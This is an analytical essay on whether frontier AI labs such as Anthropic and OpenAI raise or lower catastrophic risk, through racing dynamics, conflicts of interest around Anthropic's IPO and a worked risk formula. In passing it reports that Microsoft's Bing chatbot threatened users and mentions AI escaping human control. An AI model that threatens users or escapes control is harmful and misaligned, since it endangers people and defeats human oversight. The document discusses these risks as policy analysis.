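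Fudenberg and Koh also find that pausing becomes easier to sustain if safety research goes faster or the hazard is greater. A lab could help by doing good safety research, and it might also help by convincing its rivals that the hazard is greater than they had thought. However, if firms can hide their most capable models for a while, each has more to gain by secretly continuing. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals made a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps firms hold back, because they have time to respond to what they learn.

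### How much one careful lab can do

Gan's model roughly estimates the effect of an extra lab. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on capabilities research. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of leading the market, but the lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. With more labs, that share gets smaller and there are more competitors to take business from.

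Gan starts with three labs that each spend half of their computing power on capabilities research. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. These figures are inputs, mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't show how dangerous the real race is. With two labs, the share of computing power spent on capabilities research falls to 11%, the transition takes about 28 months, and the risk is 53%. With four, the share rises to 95%, the transition takes less than 15 months, and the risk is 81%.

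If one of the three labs cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing, its rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three labs would bring it down to 6%. A careful third lab is therefore much better than a reckless one. But Gan calculates a risk of 53% for two labs racing without a third, so on these figures even a very restrained newcomer doesn't lower the risk just by joining. The comparison is rough, partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. It also leaves out anything a careful lab might contribute besides going slowly.

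*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms moves them towards speed and raises the risk, but the entry of a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they are cautious, but a public developer wouldn't have to repay private investors.

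Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also produce too few entrants, because a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar. This suggests a higher risk among the leading labs, which hire each other's staff and mostly build the same kind of model.

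All these models assume that developers calculate their interests well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, suggests that fear matters too. Players chose between safe and unsafe steps in a simulated race. Their position in the race and their history with the opponent explained unsafe choices better than the size of the risk or their own taste for risk. Players in a game have much less at stake than a chief executive, and no safety team to challenge them. Still, the result supports Hoffman's belief that a close rival can make cautious people careless.

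### From OpenAI to Anthropic

By 2022 Alexander thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, so OpenAI could not claim to have been avoiding one. He was struck that people who feared AI kept founding AI companies and leading the investment in them. But he didn't want activists to shame these labs into slowing down, because that would mostly affect the companies that respond to shaming and let the others take the lead.

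Alexander's position is consistent because the racing argument is mainly a reason not to start a lab, and a weaker reason to close an existing one. DeepMind might have kept its lead if OpenAI had never opened, but closing OpenAI now would leave several other companies racing.

Anthropic entered a more crowded field than OpenAI had, so adding one more competitor is a weaker criticism of Anthropic. Critics have therefore focused on its founders' actions. In 2025 they accused the founders of acting as "moderate accelerationists" from the start, first by building larger and larger models at OpenAI and then by starting a rival company.

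The journalist Karen Hao's account of GPT-3 partly supports this charge. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would stay ahead for longer. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to go gradually. The plan would have given OpenAI the kind of lead that Hoffman had valued in DeepMind. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within months, and researchers at several other companies asked their managers for resources to build something similar.

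Hao also reports that Anthropic's founders felt rushed when they left. Their research suggested that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so they had only a short time to start a competitor. One person who left with Amodei told her, "we're on a clock". In April 2023, TechCrunch described a presentation to investors in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic wouldn't have needed such a model if it had meant to stay safely behind the leaders.

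The 2025 critics conceded that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI about releases, and that none of its products up to late 2024 was a major advance on what others had. But they argued that "less reckless" is still reckless. That objection is fair if the alternative was for Anthropic not to exist, but less convincing if its founders would then have stayed at OpenAI and built the same models there.

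Google and OpenAI also had plenty of reasons to race each other. In 2025, OpenAI declared a code red over Google's Gemini and moved resources away from other planned products. Anthropic's recent success must have added to the pressure, but nobody has shown how much less the labs would hurry without it.

### Whether hurry has cut testing short

A lab can hurry without neglecting safety. Under pressure, it could hire more testers, drop a side project or make its staff work weekends. The racing argument holds in full only if competition makes labs less careful as well as faster.

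There are good reasons to expect a new competitor to make other labs hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes developers rushing out their own releases after a rival announces a breakthrough, often cutting short planned safety evaluations.

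The evidence from particular labs is more ambiguous. Tan cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, some from its Superalignment team, over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. They were in a position to know, but they had also lost an internal argument. And a company can neglect safety to please investors or customers even without a close competitor.

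Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched with OpenAI's help in February 2023, is a more suggestive case. It threatened some of its users. In what he called "total guesswork", Alexander suggested that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had skipped several steps OpenAI would have insisted on, including some of the final training. If he was right, OpenAI's technology reached the public through a less careful partner that was hurrying to compete with Google, so OpenAI's own standards were only part of its effect on safety.

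Outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab has shortened its tests, because they don't know how long it had planned to test. Labs could make this much easier to judge by publishing a testing schedule before each release and explaining any later cuts.

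## The conflict-of-interest argument: judging a danger one profits from

The people who decide whether a model has had enough testing mostly work for the company that wants to sell it. Critics argue that nobody should rely on people who gain from building AI to judge whether it is safe to build. This objection matters most for labs that present themselves as safety-focused, because they justify their existence partly by claiming to judge the danger better than their competitors do.

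The argument doesn't require anyone to lie. An engineer with a lot of shares may honestly find reassuring test results more convincing than worrying ones. Someone with no shares may come to believe in the work because it is hard for people to spend years on something they think is wrong. A lab whose leaders wanted to stop might still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. The outsiders who ought to notice these pressures may be friends of the staff or hope to work with them.

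These four conflicts (money, belief, dependence and capture of the wider field) need different remedies. A founder who gives away every share no longer profits from a release, but the company still has to pay for its data centres.

### The 2017 grant page

Critics first made this argument about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. At the end of the page announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, its two technical advisers at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote on the page that it based its view of which labs were most worth getting close to "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it.

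Sarah Constantin commented on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that from the outside this "looks like nepotism". She noted that Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of the people and organisations working on AI safety, and had left Google Brain, Facebook's research group and Baidu off its list of major players. The next day she added that she didn't object to finding candidates through friends, but thought they should first pass some impersonal test, such as a review of results or a public debate. She compared this to getting a friend an interview at your company rather than simply giving her the job. Until OpenAI had passed such a test, she thought outsiders should see it as some bright people with money to try out their ideas, which might be anything from great to nonsense.

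The blogger Aceso Under Glass replied that the other major players were companies or government bodies, which couldn't take donations, and that grants aren't prizes in a fair competition. Open Philanthropy wanted to cause as much change as possible, and had said openly that it wasn't looking for the single best charity. Benjamin Hoffman agreed with parts of both arguments. The personal ties alone wouldn't have bothered him, since the funder had just as many with MIRI, which received far less. He worried more about the strategy of giving money to whoever already had the most in order to influence them. Christiano answered Constantin's doubts about his research but not her charge of nepotism.

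Open Philanthropy had few labs to choose from, as Aceso Under Glass pointed out, but a funder with few options still needs someone without ties to check whether its bet is a good one. Aceso Under Glass disclosed being a friend of Amodei's and having relied on his opinion about AI risk since before he joined OpenAI. One of the grant's defenders had therefore got their view of the danger from someone with a conflict of interest.

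The advisers were right that OpenAI would be a leading lab, so their ties didn't spoil their judgement on that question, which could be checked later. Whether the grant would make AI safer was much harder to check. A biased adviser can do more damage there, because nobody is likely to prove the adviser wrong.

All three housemates have since taken important jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. Karnofsky, who once judged from outside how careful a lab was, had joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, by early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers Anthropic tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Few people probably have more relevant experience. Part of the difficulty is that people in a field this small usually gain such experience and such ties together.

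### Shares and the public offering

Money was the smallest conflict of interest in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant. The financial conflict is now much larger. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price briefly reached $114.99 that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $88.91 the next day.

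Anthropic's seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them at about $99 billion at the last private price. At the offer price they would have been worth about $140 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, but Anthropic says in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. If all seven keep their pledges, they will still have an average of $4 billion each at the offer price. A founder who intends to give the money away may also want the share price to rise, to have more to give.

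Employees have had two chances to sell shares this year. In February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. On the first day of public trading, staff could sell 10% of their shares, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. They are still exposed to the price of the shares they keep. An employee with 10,000 shares would have lost about $260,000 on paper between Thursday's peak and Friday's close.

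The financial conflict of interest is most serious for the few people who make the most important decisions. A founder deciding whether to delay a major model for six months could move the share price a great deal. A junior engineer who plays down one bad test result will hardly move it, and so gains almost nothing. Junior staff are more likely to go along with a release because their colleagues and managers want it than because of the money.

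OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest in the foundation that oversees it. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put safety first, but it owns about 26% of the company, so it loses money if its safety committee stops a profitable release. Google DeepMind's staff work for Alphabet, whose value also depends on search and advertising, so a delayed AI model should cost them proportionately less than a similar delay would cost Anthropic's staff. But Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so it can profit from AI development even when another lab is ahead.

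Selling shares also affects how a company talks about danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote very little about the risks to everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of human extinction, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and what it would give up for safety, to sound like a normal company. Some of this is to be expected, because an offering document exists to warn investors. Yet NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei telling the audience at the Nasdaq exchange that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start.

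### What the work leads people to believe

Some critics raised this problem long before the offering. In April 2023 the independent researcher Andy Matuschak called the company's *Core views on AI safety* "awfully unpersuasive" in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the document. He objected that it did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders, employees, former employees or the company itself, all of whom he thought would face enormous pressure to speed up. He argued that if Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, it needed to explain at length how.

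This was a fair complaint. Anthropic had explained why safety research might need frontier models and admitted that building them involved a difficult trade-off. But a reader who accepted all that still couldn't tell what would stop the company from making the trade-off badly once billions of dollars depended on it.

In *Debate*, on the forum LessWrong, Ben and Lawrence argued over whether it is ethical to work at a company that advances AI capabilities. They drew their sides at random and looked for the strongest arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Lawrence, arguing that it is unethical, said that money and social pressure make it hard for staff to think clearly, and that some ideas, such as pausing AI, become unthinkable. He also argued that much safety work is ambiguous, citing RLHF, so a researcher can drift towards whatever the company finds commercially useful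 and still describe it as safety. People who join to gain influence, he added, are always tempted to save it for later.

Lawrence also argued that the labs tend to attract agreeable people, which suggests a second way for a lab's staff to end up thinking alike. People who believe that building frontier models is wrong mostly don't apply, and some employees who come to believe it leave. The remaining employees could almost all agree that their work is justified even if the job had persuaded none of them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, even if it is sincere.

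Ben defended joining a lab in some cases, such as when a person has a concrete plan for preventing a disaster or could expose wrongdoing from a senior position. He proposed that new employees publish a list of red lines before they start. They could also appoint a board of three trusted people, meet them every quarter, and promise to resign if two of them said to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that the labs would hire those who did. Both accepted that joining could be right in principle. But Lawrence guessed that fewer than ten people, out of thousands who had given safety as their reason for joining a lab, had been in the situations Ben described.

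Ben also pointed out that most of these people had few alternatives. He guessed that the labs employed about a hundred safety researchers and a hundred policy researchers, and said independent organisations had far too few places for them. If they left, most would go to another technology company or a trading firm. Their leaving would remove the conflict of interest, but also many of the people who understand the problem.

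### Debts to suppliers

A lab may be unable to slow down even if its leaders have given away their shares and think clearly about the danger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, even the smaller figure equals more than six years of revenue. The company can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, which it expects to do by selling better models.

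Anthropic could probably afford to hold back one model for several months, since it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and was already making money. A pause of several years would be harder. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

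Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also part-owners. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom provides computing equipment to Anthropic, has offered to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares as part of the offering. Google, which competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, bought about $10 billion. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. They can't use those shares to choose directors, but a supplier could still ask for better terms or give scarce chips to a customer in more of a hurry.

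### Capture of the wider field

If people inside the labs have conflicts of interest, outsiders need to check their judgement, but the labs' money increasingly reaches those outsiders too. Transformer expects much of the new Anthropic wealth to go to nonprofits associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long supported AI safety work. The founders' pledges alone were worth about $79 billion at the last private price, more than 2,600 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

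Donors who made their money at Anthropic could influence AI safety work without telling anyone what to conclude. They will naturally support projects that seem sensible to them, and a group that designs better tests for frontier models will probably seem more sensible than one that wants to shut Anthropic down. Over time the first group can hire more people and publish more reports, and the second may close, even if nobody changes an opinion to please a donor.

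Anthropic also gives money directly to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, and announced in July that its donations had reached $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). The group can't spend that money on election campaigns. Its policies may well be good, but legislators who hear from it should know that a company it wants to regulate has helped fund it.

However, the labs haven't captured everyone. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement that helped create it. Some former allies have evidently decided that their criticisms matter more than staying on good terms with the company, just as it became able to reward its friends generously. Christiano's public remarks since joining the OpenAI Foundation also show that a formal tie to a lab doesn't always keep people quiet.

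### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how much this kind of conflict can matter. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, gathered 75 papers that compared drug and medical-device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%).

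The manufacturers' studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably comes mostly from decisions that these checks miss, such as choosing a weak rival drug for the comparison or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues also found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results.

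AI labs similarly decide which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what score counts as alarming and how to summarise the results. A lab could run every test competently and still underestimate the danger. The drug research also suggests that outsiders should pay more attention to a lab's detailed results than to its summary of them.

The 27% figure doesn't carry over to AI labs. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of studies, whereas few independent groups have tested frontier models with the same access as the companies' own staff. Part of the 27% may also reflect companies' skill at picking promising drugs to test, rather than bias. The figure also measures only whether treatments work. On harmful side effects, which are closer to the question about AI, Lundh and colleagues found only four usable papers and couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

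A drug company almost always wants its product to look safe, but an AI company can have reasons to make its product look either safe or dangerous. It wants customers to trust its model, but it may also gain from warnings that make the model seem impressively powerful, or that encourage rules its competitors would find harder to follow. Discounting a lab's reassuring claims is therefore too simple a way to correct for its conflict of interest.

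### How much to discount what a lab's leaders say

A conflict of interest makes someone's reassurances weaker evidence, but a warning that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight. Suppose you think a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. An independent expert calls safe models safe 80% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. If this expert calls the new model safe, your estimate of the chance that it is safe should rise to 80%. Suppose another expert has shares in the company, and calls safe models safe 95% of the time but dangerous ones safe 70% of the time. The same verdict from the shareholder should raise your estimate only to 58%. But if the shareholder calls the model dangerous, your estimate should fall to 14%, compared with 20% after the same warning from the independent expert.

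Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development looks like a warning of this kind, since his company, Anthropic, is ahead and makes its money from the technology he wants to slow down. Karpf disagrees. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but thinks commercial ambition comes first. Amodei, he writes, was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei's proposals include outside monitoring of every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf finds them appealing in the abstract, but argues that they would all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require its rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they ever get in its way.

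If Karpf is right, the essay isn't a warning against interest and deserves no extra weight. But he also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to it, and they have little reason to welcome rules that would help only Anthropic. Their response could mean that all the leading companies would benefit from rules that newcomers would struggle to meet, or that Altman and Musk are worried too.

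A proposal can help the person who makes it and still be a good idea. A car maker that already fits seat belts would gain from a law that made its competitors fit them, and the law would still save lives. Karpf's argument is a reason for legislators to get advice from people other than Amodei and to write the details themselves, but it doesn't show that slowing down would fail to reduce the risk. Similarly, Anthropic's case for doing safety research on frontier models depends on whether that research works, whoever profits from it.

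Outsiders have biases too. A writer known for criticising technology companies would find it awkward to praise one, and a nonprofit that raises money to prevent a disaster has a reason to keep donors worried. People who turned down a job at a lab may want to feel that they were right. These biases are good reasons to check critics' arguments carefully, but they don't cancel out the labs' biases. No critic has nearly as much money depending on the answer as a founder, whose stake is worth about $20 billion on average at the offer price.

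Defenders of the labs also point out that employees would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, whereas tobacco executives could choose not to smoke. But the rewards of AI are shared less evenly than the danger. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of making its founders billionaires and curing several diseases. A founder might think the gamble worthwhile while a schoolteacher would not, although both face the same chance of death. People who think they can make a dangerous technology safer may also accept the risk in good faith but overestimate how much they are helping.

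### What the remedies can do

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Constantin could criticise Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI because the funder had published them. Readers can discount an opinion once they know who is paying for it, but the person with the conflict still makes the decision, and Open Philanthropy made the grant despite its ties. A legal filing such as Anthropic's is more useful than a blog post, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But a filing covers what investors need to know, so it may include little about dangers to people who own no shares.

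Founders and staff can reduce the financial conflict by giving up their shares, but only if the decision is irrevocable, because a founder who makes a revocable pledge can still keep the money. A lab could also let people who own no shares and are paid entirely in cash decide whether a model is safe enough to release. This would reduce their financial conflict, but it would do little about their loyalty to colleagues and nothing about the company's debts to its suppliers.

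Changing who controls the company can protect it from impatient investors. Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each can give away 98% of the shares they held at the offering without losing a say in how to cast those votes, so ordinary shareholders can't force them to hurry. But this also concentrates power in seven people with large conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to balance them, since its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of the board. Mowshowitz, however, believes the founders and employees together could overrule it. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes the law professor Ann Lipton as saying that the trust and the founders hold the power between them, and that outsiders can only decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests.

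Outside evaluators could check insiders' judgement, but Karpf doubts they would stay independent if they worked at Anthropic's offices. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, their pay will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. Bank supervisors also work alongside bank employees, but the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

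Public funding and legal powers would deal with the worst of this conflict of interest, because a lab could no longer dismiss an evaluator who annoyed it. But the field would be no larger, so a government agency would have to recruit many of its experts from the labs and would lose some back to them a few years later. The agency could require them to sell their shares before they start and wait a year or two before returning to the industry, but it would have to pay enough to still attract good people.

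## What the disagreement turns on, worked with numbers

Even if outside evaluators kept Anthropic's safety decisions perfectly honest, someone worried about racing might still regret that the company exists, because better decisions at one lab don't restore the months of preparation that the world loses when every lab hurries. Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, and the obvious one is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

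### A formula for one lab's effect

Suppose that one AI system will be decisive, meaning it is the first system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it is built badly. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a particular lab did not exist. With probability *q*, the lab builds the decisive system, and the risk is then *s*. (Here *s* is a level of risk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, it was a level of safety.) Otherwise a rival builds the system, but the lab's example has cut the rival's risk by a share *d*, to *r*(1 − *d*).

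The lab may also lower the risk by an amount *g* through its effect on laws and policy. If its lobbying weakens the laws, *g* is negative. Finally, the lab brings the decisive system forward by *a* months, and each lost month adds *m* to the risk. With the lab, the total risk is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*(1 − *d*) − *g* + *am*

Subtracting this from *r* gives the lab's effect:

**Fall in risk due to the lab = *q*(*r* − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*dr* + *g* − *am***

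The first term is the benefit of replacing a less careful developer, and the second is the benefit of the race to the top. Amodei claims that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist, which is the same as claiming that the result is positive.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values here are made up. Suppose the risk is 20% without the lab and 15% if the lab builds the decisive system, which it has a 30% chance of doing. Suppose also that the lab's example cuts its rivals' risk by 5%, that the lab has no effect on policy, and that each lost month adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk.

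Taking a rival's place then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, and influencing the other labs lowers it by 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7 points, for a total of 2.2 points. Each month by which the lab speeds AI up adds 0.3 points, so the lab lowers the risk overall if the speedup is less than about 7.3 months (2.2 ÷ 0.3). A three-month speedup leaves the risk 1.3 points lower, and a twelve-month speedup leaves it 1.4 points higher.

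If rivals copy nothing from the lab, it does net harm once it speeds up AI development by more than five months. If it is also no more careful than they are, any speedup does net harm.

At this value of *m*, a year's delay would lower the risk by 3.6 percentage points. At that rate, a 20% risk would vanish in about five and a half years, which is hard to believe, so the formula is only suitable for fairly short delays.

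### Which numbers each side would change

The table starts from the example with a three-month speed-up and changes only the values shown. A negative result means the lab raises the risk.

| Position | Changed value | Fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | None | 1.3 |
| The capabilities would have come just as soon anyway | *a* = 0 months | 2.2 |
| Pressure from staff and outsiders makes the lab much more careful (wedge argument) | *s* = 10% | 2.8 |
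| Rivals copy a great deal (race to the top) | *d* = 20% | 3.4 |
| Delay makes later progress more sudden (compute overhang) | *m* = −0.1 points | 2.5 |
| The lab draws in money and talent and speeds up the whole field | *a* = 12 months | −1.4 |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up (racing argument) | *d* = −10% | −0.8 |
| Money and loyalty make the lab no safer than its rivals (conflict-of-interest argument) | *s* = 20% | −0.2 |
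| The lab's lobbying weakens the law | *g* = −2 points | −0.7 |
| Moderate care is no use against a very hard problem | *s* = 20%, *d* = 0 | −0.9 |

Two people could agree on every number except *s* and still disagree about whether the lab should exist. They could argue about racing for hours without realizing that *s* is the reason they disagree.

Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2–5%, and guessed that this could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. At 0.3 points a month, that would add only about 0.1 points to the risk, though the participant thought ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways. Rethink Priorities estimated the speed-up from OpenAI's early discoveries at six months, with a range of one to eighteen.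 If the decisive system arrived earlier by the full amount, the risk would rise by between 0.3 and 5.4 points, a range wide enough to support either answer. It might not arrive that much earlier, since launching a product three months early doesn't necessarily make every later system three months early.

Karnofsky thinks the speed-up is small. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he expected that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, because other people would take the investment and much of the talent. Although he would like AI to develop more slowly, he thought their staying away would be bad on balance. Anthropic employs only some of these people, so by his reasoning its effect on timing must be smaller still. He said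 his ties to the company meant he wasn't neutral.

People know even less about how much a lost month matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers have apparently put much more effort into predicting when powerful AI will arrive than into studying how the date affects the risk. A month lost in 2016, when there was little to experiment on, probably mattered less than a month lost now. The sign of *m* is also uncertain, because advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.

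### Whether a more careful lab is a safer one

Amodei's case depends on care making a real difference to the outcome. In his November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster varies with how developers train their models, how well they understand the models' inner workings, and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. If he is right, *s* could be well below *r*.

But a lab can be much more careful than its rivals and hardly any safer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, described people who think that controlling AI requires a hundred things, of which the world is doing perhaps half. They would expect a lab that did sixty of them to fail anyway. Karnofsky calls this the "logistic success curve", after an S-shaped graph on which the chance of success stays near zero until the precautions pass some threshold, and then rises steeply. On this view, both *r* − *s* and *d* are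 close to zero for any lab that falls short of the threshold.

Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He replied that an AI can have some aims its developers didn't want without being determined to seize power, just as people with conflicting desires do useful work together. AI systems of roughly human ability might then do enough safety research to prepare for stronger ones. The dispute is about how AI behaves, so knowing how conscientious Anthropic's staff are would not settle it.

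Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, is much closer to the threshold view. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he writes that the company's participation in the race makes everyone "fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". He accepts that some people there do very useful safety work, but thinks its main use is to show that alignment is hard. In the formula, such work lowers the risk mostly through *g*, and only if governments act on it.

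Karnofsky also conceded that Anthropic would probably make little difference if nobody copied it or learned from it, since he expected a couple of other companies to have models about as good. His defence therefore relies more on *d* and *g* than on Anthropic building the decisive system. He hopes Anthropic can make safety measures practical enough for rivals to adopt, and publish evidence about AI that leads to regulation.

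Someone can think that a lab lowers the risk and still find the remaining risk appalling. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

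These views are consistent because the formula measures how much the lab changes the risk. In the example with a three-month speed-up, the lab cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18.7%. That would be a great achievement for one company, but the world would still face almost a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith added that imagining a world without Anthropic requires imagining what its staff would do instead. If they would improve safety at OpenAI or advise governments, *r* and the benefit of having Anthropic are both lower than they first appear. He counted the company's large share of the field's safety talent as one argument that it might be harmful.

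Someone considering a job at a lab can use the same quantities on a smaller scale. An engineer who makes training faster mainly adds to *a*, while a researcher who finds an easy way to detect deception may lower *s* and raise *d*. Samin tells people not to advance capabilities at Anthropic but has no strong view on alignment jobs there. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* also says that jobs at frontier AI companies are the best option for some people but that some roles may be extremely harmful. It advises people who take one of these jobs to be willing to leave.

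### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one lab at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose removing either OpenAI or Anthropic would delay dangerous AI by two months, because the other would keep the field moving, but removing both would delay it by twenty months. At 0.3 points of risk a month, each lab could truthfully say that its own speed-up had added only 0.6 points, but the two together would have added 6. A founder who considers only the effect of one more lab can therefore miss most of the harm that a series of such labs causes.

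It also assumes that a single system decides the outcome, which makes some sense for an AI that escapes human control but much less for misuse. Wiblin pointed out that a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can try every available model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, just as police usually contain crime even though criminals follow fewer rules. That is reassuring for dangers that defenders have time to fight, but less so for an engineered disease, where one successful attack might be catastrophic.

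Besides the risk of a catastrophe, a small group might use AI to take power and keep it, with the technology working exactly as its owners intended. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* estimates that the future would be worth about 30–50% more if advanced AI came on a medium timeline than on a short one, mainly because a fast arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. But it estimates that a medium timeline is also 55–90% better than a long one, because authoritarian governments would have more influence if AI came late. These figures depend heavily on political guesswork, but if they are even roughly right, a month's delay could be good or bad depending on how soon AI would otherwise arrive.

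If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 5.2 million a month. An extreme assumption is that advanced AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive. A month's delay would then save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The 0.3-point reduction in the example is almost five times that, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. The lost benefits therefore matter most to people who already think an extra month adds very little safety.

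### Whether a sum should decide it

In the example, the lab's founders set out to build a system that they think has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and almost none of the people it could kill have agreed to this risk. Many critics think building it is wrong even if somebody else would have done worse. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well.

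Karnofsky accepts the moral rule behind one version of this objection: even though one wrapper makes no difference, littering is wrong because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do refrained. If every AI company wished they could all slow down, he would apply the same rule to them. But he believes that many competitors don't want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic left. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, where nobody would accuse you of failing to cooperate with the tigers.

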